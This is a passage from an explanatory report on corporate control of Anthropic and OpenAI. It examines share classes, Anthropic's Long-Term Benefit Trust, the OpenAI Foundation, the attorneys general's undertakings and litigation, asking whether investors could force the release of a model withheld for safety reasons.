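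1. Who can get a withheld model released, or the safety threshold lowered, by giving an order, using a veto or replacing the people in charge?
2. If the decision-makers are deadlocked, does the model stay withheld or go on sale?
3. What money, computing or business could an outsider withdraw, how soon, and how long could the developer hold out?
4. Can anyone else run the model without the developer's agreement?

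The test would have to cover founders, lenders, suppliers and governments as well as shareholders, and count power they hold but have not used.

On its original terms, Eastmere cannot order the release or replace Calder's directors, and it has no copy of the weights that it may use. Its power falls under the third question. Suppose the contract guarantees Calder's present capacity but lets Eastmere refuse any expansion. Calder could then hold back the model for six months and keep all its current servers. But if Eastmere refused to expand, Calder could not rent the extra computing for its next model, because the exclusive contract bars it from using another supplier. Eastmere could therefore make a short delay uncomfortable and a long one very expensive. Without exclusivity, it would have that power only until Calder found another supplier.

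The hard part is deciding how much pressure is too much. Almost any large customer or supplier can make a delay costly, so a test that caught all of them would be of little use. A regulator could use time as the threshold and ask whether the developer could keep a model off the market for six months after an outsider withdrew everything it legally could.

Bank regulation provides a precedent for writing a control test for a single industry. Under the law the Federal Reserve applies, a company controls a bank if it has 25% of any class of voting shares, controls the election of most directors, or has a "controlling influence" over management or policies. In 2020 the Federal Reserve specified which combinations of shares, board seats, shared staff, business dealings and contract terms can lead to a finding of control, according to White & Case's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Rule Updating Controlling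 Influence Framework* (2020). The rule also takes non-voting shares into account.

A regulator that wrote similar rules for AI developers would need to see their supply contracts and investor side letters in full. The CMA had that access when it examined Microsoft and OpenAI, but it removed many of the relevant terms from the published decision at the companies' request.

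## Who controls Anthropic, and what can its investors do?

No outside investor controls Anthropic. A trust with no claim on the profits elects four of the seven directors, and a company owned by seven co-founders casts just over half of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in shares without general voting rights. Neither can order Anthropic to release a model or vote out the people withholding one. To reverse a safety decision, they would have to persuade the founders or apply economic pressure.

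### The five classes of shares

Anthropic reorganised its shares for the November 2026 listing. The table combines information from the prospectus and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which quotes the prospectus's governance chapters.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
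| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | The Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

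The single Class F share always gives the Founder LLC 50.1% of the combined Class A and Class F votes, so new share sales can't dilute the founders' majority. When Class A holders have 1,000 votes, the Class F share carries about 1,004. If Anthropic then sells another 500 Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 1,506 votes against 1,500. Its votes also increase when a strategic partner sells Class N shares to an outsider and they turn into Class A.

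Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Together, the co-founders' shares make up roughly a tenth of the company, so if they vote those shares the same way, they have at least 55% of the general votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but the Class F share would still let them decide general votes afterwards.

According to the prospectus, public shareholders generally cannot affect a shareholder vote or the election of directors "regardless of how they vote". As a partial exception, Delaware law usually gives a class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that would worsen that class's rights. This vote protects the terms of an investment, but it gives shareholders no say over when a model goes on sale.

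### If the founders disagree or leave

The Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out, any four can decide the vote. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, is not a member. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) also reports that the seven can name ranked successors and keep the names confidential. Shareholders may therefore not know who would replace a founder.

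If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this rule matters mainly if someone abstains or a departure leaves an even number. Suppose six members split three to three over a board candidate, and 60% of Class A votes support the candidate. The Class F share then also casts 60% of its votes for the candidate, who wins. A split among the founders would therefore give the large funds that buy Class A shares a say they otherwise lack.

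The Class F share expires if the number of founders in the LLC stays below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust would keep its majority, because the Class T share has no expiry date.

### How the trust got its seats

Anthropic created the Class T shares in 2023, when its Series C funding round closed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the original five: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who all ran charitable organisations. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company.

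*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that the trust could at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Each increase took effect on a set date or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money, whichever came first, and fast fundraising brought the increases forward. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust was due to gain the right to a majority in November 2024. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust.

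The trust was slow to use these rights. It was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the trust's choice, software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. According to Anthropic, trust-appointed directors became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. That was about 17 months after the trust became entitled to a majority.

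Kreps resigned five weeks later. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, this left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had still not filled the seat on 7 October. The trust therefore went at least four months without the board majority it was entitled to. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied board vote. If the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a launch and the other three had disagreed, he could have decided the matter.

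Outsiders also disagree about which directors the trust had chosen. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei among the four it had on the board in April 2026. loops lists her among the directors elected by ordinary shareholders and names Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, as the trust's fourth director. If Fried and Reiter are right, the majority announced in April depended on an Anthropic executive, who would probably find it harder than an outsider to vote against management.

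The trust's membership has also changed. Matheny and Christiano, the two founding trustees who knew most about AI risk, had left by spring 2024. By October 2026 the trustees were Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trust had reasonable expertise on foreign policy and economic disruption but less on the loss of human control over AI.

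### The dispute over the trust's power

Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, set out the main criticism in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large that majority had to be. He argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

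Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe" and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The trust's legal advisers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the provisions protected shareholders against the trustees' mistakes. The threshold would rise, they wrote, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

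Stein-Perlman later obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. It set out two ways for shareholders to approve a change to the trust's rights under the charter:

| Period | By separate groups | By all voting shares together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common shares, of Series A shares and of other voting preferred shares | 75% |
| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting common shares, 50% of Series A shares and 75% of other voting preferred shares | 85% |

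Non-voting preferred shares did not count under either route, so the large technology companies' non-voting stakes gave them no say in the decision. An amendment also needed the support of 75% of the directors, which on a board of seven means six, including at least three of the trust's four directors. AI Lab Watch concluded that the charter protected the trust fairly well, but that the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, might contain an easier route.

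He also worried that the company and some long-standing shareholders could give the trustees orders, because the trust agreement lets them enforce the trust. That worry has probably been answered. In an update to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that an independent person had told him this power was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so someone else must be able to.

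Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both at Harvard, defend the shareholders' power to end the arrangement, which they call a "kill switch". They point to Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, on the company's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew an Israeli company's licence to sell the ice cream. Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to keep selling permanently. The directors' decision therefore harmed Unilever and led to the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter argue that the kill switch makes a similar failure at Anthropic less likely, though it also weakens the trustees' ability to protect the public.

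They doubt that shareholders would use the switch if humanity were really in danger. That may be true if everyone can see the danger. But in a dispute over a withheld model, the trustees and shareholders would probably disagree about whether humanity was in danger, and directors who feared removal might give way before anyone called a vote.

The listing changed who could use any power to override the trust. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no provision that let shareholders do this, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret on 7 October. Outside shareholders now have at most 49.9% of the general votes. If the agreement counts votes in the ordinary way, they need the Class F share, and therefore the founders' support, to reach a majority. They could still act alone if the agreement excludes that share or counts each class separately.

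### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if they have the employees' support (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He also expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over if enough of them leave.

The employees' Class E shares fit this reading. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use them as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says their purpose is to vote on "specified protections". A class that votes on almost nothing else would be a natural check on changes to the trust.

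But the founders and employees cannot overrule the trust at an ordinary shareholders' meeting. Their shares do not elect the trust's four directors, and under Delaware law only the class that elected those directors can remove them without cause. The founders and employees would have to change the trust's rights instead, either in the charter or through the trust agreement. The trust's strength depends on how large a vote that change requires. Neither the cover of the prospectus nor Mowshowitz's summary gives the figure.

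The figure makes a large difference to how much support the founders need. If the old 85% rule still applied and the Class F share counted towards it, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the Class A votes. A rule that required only the Class F share and a simple majority of employees would be far easier to satisfy. If the old requirement for 75% of directors also still applied, the founders and employees would need the support of three of the trust's directors to amend the charter.

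Employees might not side with safety. Many own shares in the company, and Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note's prediction that staff paid in equity will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. But many joined Anthropic because of its mission, so a vote on whether to disempower the trust over a withheld model could go either way.

### What the large investors hold

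Court filings that became public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could not own more than 15%. Google had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Amazon had committed $8 billion by November 2024 through notes convertible into non-voting shares, and it had no board seat either. Both companies now hold Class N shares.

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. If Microsoft and Nvidia hold Class A shares instead, they can vote, but their votes are part of the 49.9% that cannot outvote the founders.

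Some suppliers bought more shares when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google paid about $10 billion and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion. At the offer price of $83, Google bought about 120 million shares, less than 1% of the company. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund of its own, but these shares do not give the fund a vote on the company's direction.

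Earlier investors had more formal power. Those who held voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, which had led the Series C round. Until 2026, the charter also said that certain board decisions might need approval from either this director or at least 61% of the board. The trust's four directors made up only 57%, so they needed one more vote on those decisions, which were listed in a private contract called the Investors' Rights Agreement. Fried and Reiter note that the list could in theory have covered every major decision, in which case the trust's directors could have blocked any of them but approved none without another vote.

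If that rule required 61% of the board to approve a release, the trust's directors could still have blocked one, but they could not have approved one alone. If the rule covered new safety policies, the investors' director and two others could have stopped the trust's majority from adopting one.

The September 2026 charter dropped the 61% rule. The investors' director kept some power over new share issues, and loops thought the director probably had other rights under the private agreement. After the listing, the trust and the Founder LLC together elect every director, as Popular AI explains, so the preferred shareholders no longer have their own seat. Private agreements like this one usually lose most of their vetoes when a company goes public.

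The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that Anthropic was asking existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. Investors who could have bargained for a lasting veto evidently accepted a structure that gave them none. They may have trusted the founders' commercial judgement, or thought the listing was worth more to them than the votes.

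### Who is a controlling stockholder under Delaware law?

The trust meets the statutory test because it can choose a majority of the board. It doesn't matter that the trust owns only one share and has no claim on profits.

The Founder LLC probably qualifies too, because it has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including director elections. This is arguable, since those votes elect only three of the seven directors. If the 50.1% didn't settle the question, a court would have to decide whether the LLC still has power equivalent to a majority holder's. The LLC has more than one third of the votes, and its members include the chief executive and president, who manage the business, but the trust chooses most of the board.

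Amazon and Google are far from being controllers of Anthropic. Their Class N shares have no votes in director elections, and neither company can fill a majority of the board. To count as a controller, even an outsider with Class A shares would need about two thirds of the class to reach one third of the general votes, and would also need managerial authority. The investors therefore do not owe other shareholders a controller's duties.

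As at other companies, these duties would do little to protect a safety decision, because the trustees have no financial stake and the founders would normally gain from an early launch only in the same way as other shareholders.

### The trust's role in safety decisions

The trustees influence Anthropic's decisions by choosing directors and giving advice. The trust does not run the company's safety tests or approve each release. According to Popular AI, the prospectus says the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

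Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the trust a right to information. Under the versions in force in 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees could object in either case, but the policy did not give them a veto.

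The framework changed in February 2026. Fried and Reiter cite a report that Anthropic would no longer hold back work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The trust had not yet appointed a majority of the directors then. *The Filing*, a blog post published on thesythesis.ai in the summer of 2026, says the trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which set out the dangers of its models. A review could make a weak safety case harder to defend, but it wouldn't by itself stop a release.

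The charter separately entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions; loops lists a transfer of most of the company's shares and a transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice period for a share transfer is five calendar days, according to AI Lab Watch. The trust cannot veto the transaction, so its directors would have to meet and block it within that time. Notice of a model transfer is more useful for safety, because a partner with its own copy might be able to run the model after Anthropic had decided to withhold it.

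The trustees can also give safety less weight than OpenAI's directors must give it. Fried and Reiter point out that the trust's purposes include shareholders' financial interests, and that nothing requires its directors to ignore profit, even on safety and security questions.

### What investors can still do

No publicly known right lets an investor order Anthropic to release a model. Google and Amazon had rights to be consulted on significant business issues when the CMA examined their investments in 2024. If those rights survived the listing, the two companies could object to a delayed release before the public heard about the delay. A contractual veto over launches would be important enough that Anthropic would normally have to disclose it to buyers of its shares.

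Replacing the decision-makers is even harder. Investors cannot remove the directors the trust chooses, and they can elect other directors only if the founders are deadlocked or enough founders have left. Even then, investors would choose only a minority of the board. Their best chance would be to persuade four founders to act for them. The founders could replace the three directors the trust does not choose, and might be able to overrule the trust with the employees' help.

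Investors would often not need the board's support to get a model released, because Anthropic's managers decide on most releases. Two of the founders run the company. If investors persuaded those two to launch a model, the trust's directors would have to learn of the plan and vote together to stop it. They could do so with all four of their seats filled. With one seat vacant, the vote could tie, and they could lose if the chief executive still had the power to break ties.

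Investors could also sue under the public benefit rules over a delay. They would need $2 million of stock to do so, which is only about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Even a weak claim would take time to defend against and might force the company to hand over internal documents about its safety decisions.

Of the ways investors can influence Anthropic, economic pressure depends least on formal rights. Google had offered Anthropic another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that remained after its share purchase. Threatening to withhold the remainder would put less pressure on Anthropic than it would have before the listing. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private share sale, and Mowshowitz puts the cash it already had at $131 billion. Google's remaining $10 billion is about 4% of the combined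 $248 billion.

Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, more than three times that cash. Anthropic will have to pay most of this from future sales or new financing, so a long delay to an important model would be expensive even if no investor made a threat. Several of its shareholders, including Google, Amazon and Broadcom, are also suppliers, and their power over it as suppliers does not depend on how many votes they have.

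## Does a nonprofit control OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, legally controls OpenAI. It chooses every director of the operating company, although it owns less than a quarter of the shares. Microsoft owns slightly more but chooses no directors. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the operating company's board. Critics therefore doubt that they would use their control to stop a profitable release.

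### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so it set up a *capped-profit company*, in which investors' returns were limited and the excess belonged to the nonprofit. The structure worked as follows:

1. The nonprofit wholly owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC.
2. The managing company ran the commercial business, which was at first a partnership and later a limited liability company. The nonprofit's board therefore had the final say over the business.
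3. Investors and employees held claims on the profits. Their votes covered only ordinary investor protections, and they agreed that OpenAI's mission came before their returns.
4. Once an investor had received its maximum return, any further profits on its stake went to the nonprofit.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so a fund that put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If the fund's share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get $500 million of it.

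OpenAI set lower multiples for later investors. According to press reports, it also agreed that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that increase applied to the fund in the example, its $1 billion limit would double in about four years and reach about $38 billion in 20 years.

An investor that has reached its profit cap gains nothing from an earlier launch, so the caps could have made investors more patient about safety delays. But OpenAI was still losing money, and its investors were nowhere near their caps and had the usual reasons to want revenue soon.

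### Why investors wanted it changed

Investors held claims on profits instead of ordinary shares, the caps on those profits differed between funding rounds, and a company in this form would have been awkward to list on a stock exchange. In December 2024 OpenAI said that investors needed conventional equity to provide money on the scale it required. Press reports said that investors in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could already ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and SoftBank later obtained a similar right to cut its own funding.

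OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended both the nonprofit's control and the caps on investors' returns. A new public benefit corporation would have run OpenAI, while the nonprofit held shares in it and ran charitable projects in health care, education and science. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's Attorney General to intervene. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still accused the group of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

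Investors could have withheld tens of billions of dollars, and that pressure helped them get uncapped returns. They did not get the right to choose directors, largely because two state officials could have gone to court to stop them from gaining control.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it converted the commercial business into OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit still controls. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares. The Foundation received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

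The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. According to the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The memorandum does not call the board's power to remove directors "sole". This is consistent with the corporate filings, which let shareholders remove some directors by a two-thirds vote.

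The Foundation is a controlling stockholder under section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute because it can choose a majority of the board. It therefore owes the other shareholders a controller's duties. A delay for safety reasons would not normally breach those duties, because the Foundation would lose money along with the other shareholders.

Microsoft is not a controlling stockholder. It cannot choose most of the directors, and its 27% stake would fall short of the one-third threshold even if every share carried a vote for directors. An alliance with other investors might not give it control, because none of them can appoint a director either.

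The removal vote gives investors only limited power over the board. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. Even then, they could remove at most a third of the board in a year, or two directors on a board of seven. Suppose such a board has voted four to three to withhold a model, and shareholders remove two of the four who voted to withhold it. The remaining directors would favor release three to two, but only until the Foundation filled the empty seats, which it could do immediately.

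### The 2026 funding round

OpenAI completed a much larger funding round at the end of March 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. If the full $122 billion buys new shares at that valuation, they make up 14.3% of the company (122/852), and every earlier stake shrinks by the same proportion. The Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to about 22.3%.

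The table gives estimates made in this way, not figures that OpenAI has published.

| Holder | Share before the round | Estimated share after it | Directors it can appoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% | All |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% | None |
| SoftBank | 11% | 13% | None |
| Amazon | None | 6% | None |
| Nvidia | Very small | 3.5% | None |

An unofficial ownership table described by The VC Corner and labelled "estimated/reconstructed" puts SoftBank's stake slightly lower, at 11.75%. By either estimate, no investor holds close to one third. Microsoft's stake would be worth nearly $200 billion at the new valuation. Microsoft had paid in $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026), a site that summarises company filings.

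Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares. But it slightly weakens the Foundation in removal votes, where about 86% of the other shares would now be enough to remove a director. The company can also issue more Class B shares in acquisitions without the Foundation's consent. The memorandum mentions this as an exception to the rule on new shares that vote for directors, so Class B shares probably count in removal votes.

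Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. This condition gives Amazon no formal say over releases, but it gives OpenAI's management a large financial incentive to meet one of the two targets. If OpenAI met neither, Amazon's stake would be about 2%.

### Has OpenAI filed to go public?

OpenAI's listing papers of June 2026 are still confidential, so outsiders can't yet read what is in them about control. American rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The published version would have to explain the Class N shares, the removal vote and any vetoes investors keep. The Foundation's power over director elections would probably also make OpenAI a controlled company under stock exchange rules, as Anthropic is.

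In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" and pointed to the work that safety and alignment would require. A listing was also one of Amazon's two conditions for its $35 billion, and the easier one to check. The delay is some evidence that the prospect of this money was not enough to make OpenAI list sooner, but Altman may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

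By December, OpenAI's IPO was expected in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. A company that has to lower its price is less able to refuse investors' conditions, though no published report says they asked for power over releases.

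### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over the restructuring because they supervise the nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds charitable assets in California. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta said he would not oppose the deal in court, but neither formally approved it. Each obtained undertakings in return, and the two sets overlap heavily.

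| Subject | Undertaking | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases | The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation's board decides who sits on the committee |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | Directors can disagree about what the mission requires |
| Separate directors | At least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board by October 2026 | The others can serve on both boards |
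| Fundamental changes | The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice | Notice is not a veto |
| Reporting | Annual public reports; regular meetings with California's Attorney General | The reports concern progress towards the mission, not individual releases |

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman among its members. In September 2024 Altman left, and the board gave the committee its present powers, led by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company's own board cannot dissolve it. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Its formal powers are clear, but outsiders have no record from which to judge how readily it uses them.

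The duty to tell California about changes to the committee's authority does not cover changes to its membership. A board that wanted a more permissive committee could appoint different members without giving notice, as long as the chair did not sit on the company's board.

Under the mission-only rule, an investor's complaint that a six-month delay would cost it $5 billion is legally irrelevant. But many financial arguments can be restated in terms of OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could argue that OpenAI cannot pursue its mission if it runs out of money, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The rule also applies only to directors. Managers make most release decisions, and the rule covers those decisions only if the board or committee takes them up.

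Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, called the rule a "critical foundational requirement" and welcomed it.

The Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that would materially reduce the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete. The Attorney General may hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

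These provisions matter because the Foundation can choose to give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. Its board, whose members choose their own successors, makes that decision. No investor can force the board to give up the shares, but if the directors agreed to do so, only an attorney general or a court could intervene.

### Who can enforce the promises

The memorandum is between the California Attorney General and the nonprofit. They must take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent, though a later Attorney General could give that consent. The Attorney General declined to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and reserved all other rights, which would include the general power to supervise charities. Delaware's Attorney General has similar powers over Delaware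 nonprofits.

Members of the public, employees and safety researchers cannot sue under the memorandum. Shareholders can sue the company's directors under the public benefit rules, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at the March valuation. The Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank and Nvidia all qualify. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does too. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he revealed at a trial in 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Most of these holders would gain more from an early release than from a late one.

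Enforcement in court would also be slow. If the company ignored the committee and released a model, the Foundation could replace the company's directors that day, while a court case would probably take months. If the Foundation's own board had approved the release, an attorney general would have to show that the directors had broken an undertaking or a duty, which is harder than showing that they had made a bad decision about risk.

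### Would the Foundation use its control?

Critics objected as soon as the deal closed. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported concerns among experts and advocates. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. That slightly overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. But he returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

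Much of the criticism concerns the overlapping boards. After the economist Larry Summers resigned in November 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Foundation directors asked to overrule the company would usually be reviewing a decision they had already helped to make. If the membership was otherwise unchanged, the commitment to have a second Foundation director who was not on the company's board by October 2026 would still have left six people on both boards.

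OpenAI replies that both organisations have the same mission, so a director who serves on both boards has no divided loyalty on safety. The undertakings also require most of the company's directors to be independent of management, and directors on both boards to take annual training in their duties to each. The company's own chief compliance officer helps give that training. Overlap has a practical advantage, because directors who sit on the company's board learn about its models early. But Kolter, as an observer, gets much of the same information without voting on the company's business.

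The Foundation's stake in OpenAI could also make it reluctant to support a long delay. OpenAI valued the stake at over $180 billion in early 2026. If news of a delay reduced the value of OpenAI's shares by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $18 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other charitable work. OpenAI presents this link as a benefit, since a more valuable company can support more philanthropy. On safety matters, the charter bars the company's directors from considering the Foundation's loss as a shareholder. But the Foundation's own directors might still regard a larger charitable budget as part of benefiting humanity.

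People also dispute whether the nonprofit gave up too much when the caps were removed. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion and the nonprofit would have received only what was left above them. The table compares that right with owning 26% of the company, ignoring the warrant and later dilution.

| Total value to distribute | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
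| --- | --- | --- |
| $852 billion | Nothing | $222 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and increasingly worse above that. Critics care most about the last row, because the caps were originally meant to share the gains with the public if OpenAI became enormously successful. Altman argued in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one developer might dominate, but not in a world with many good AI companies. The warrant returns part of the gain to the Foundation if the share price rises more than tenfold.

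Investors also have more reason to oppose delays now that their profits are no longer capped. Under the old terms, they would have stopped benefiting from further profits if OpenAI had become successful enough, but now they benefit however large the profits become.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He already owned a competitor, xAI. Two claims went to the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its $10 billion investment in 2023. He asked the court to award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm and to remove Altman from the board, so winning could have replaced one of the people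 who decide on OpenAI's releases.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. According to the Daily Journal, she had twice refused to end the case over timing before the trial, because Musk's account of events put his claims within the limit.

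Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise or whether the nonprofit actually controlled the company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, presented the verdict as a rejection of Musk's whole account, while Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Musk's description is closer to what the court decided, although a successful time-limit defence ends a claim as completely as any other defence.

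The 2025 recapitalisation happened after Musk first sued. If the same three-year limit applied to that deal, someone could still challenge it until about October 2028. Few people would be entitled to do so, because charity law leaves most enforcement to the attorneys general, and both have already agreed not to object.

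## Did investors overturn the OpenAI board in November 2023?

Investors helped reverse the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman, but they probably could not have done it alone. The strongest threat came from OpenAI's employees, nearly all of whom said they would leave. Microsoft made leaving easier by offering them jobs. The dispute was about who should run the company, and the board was not withholding a model.

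### From the dismissal to the new board

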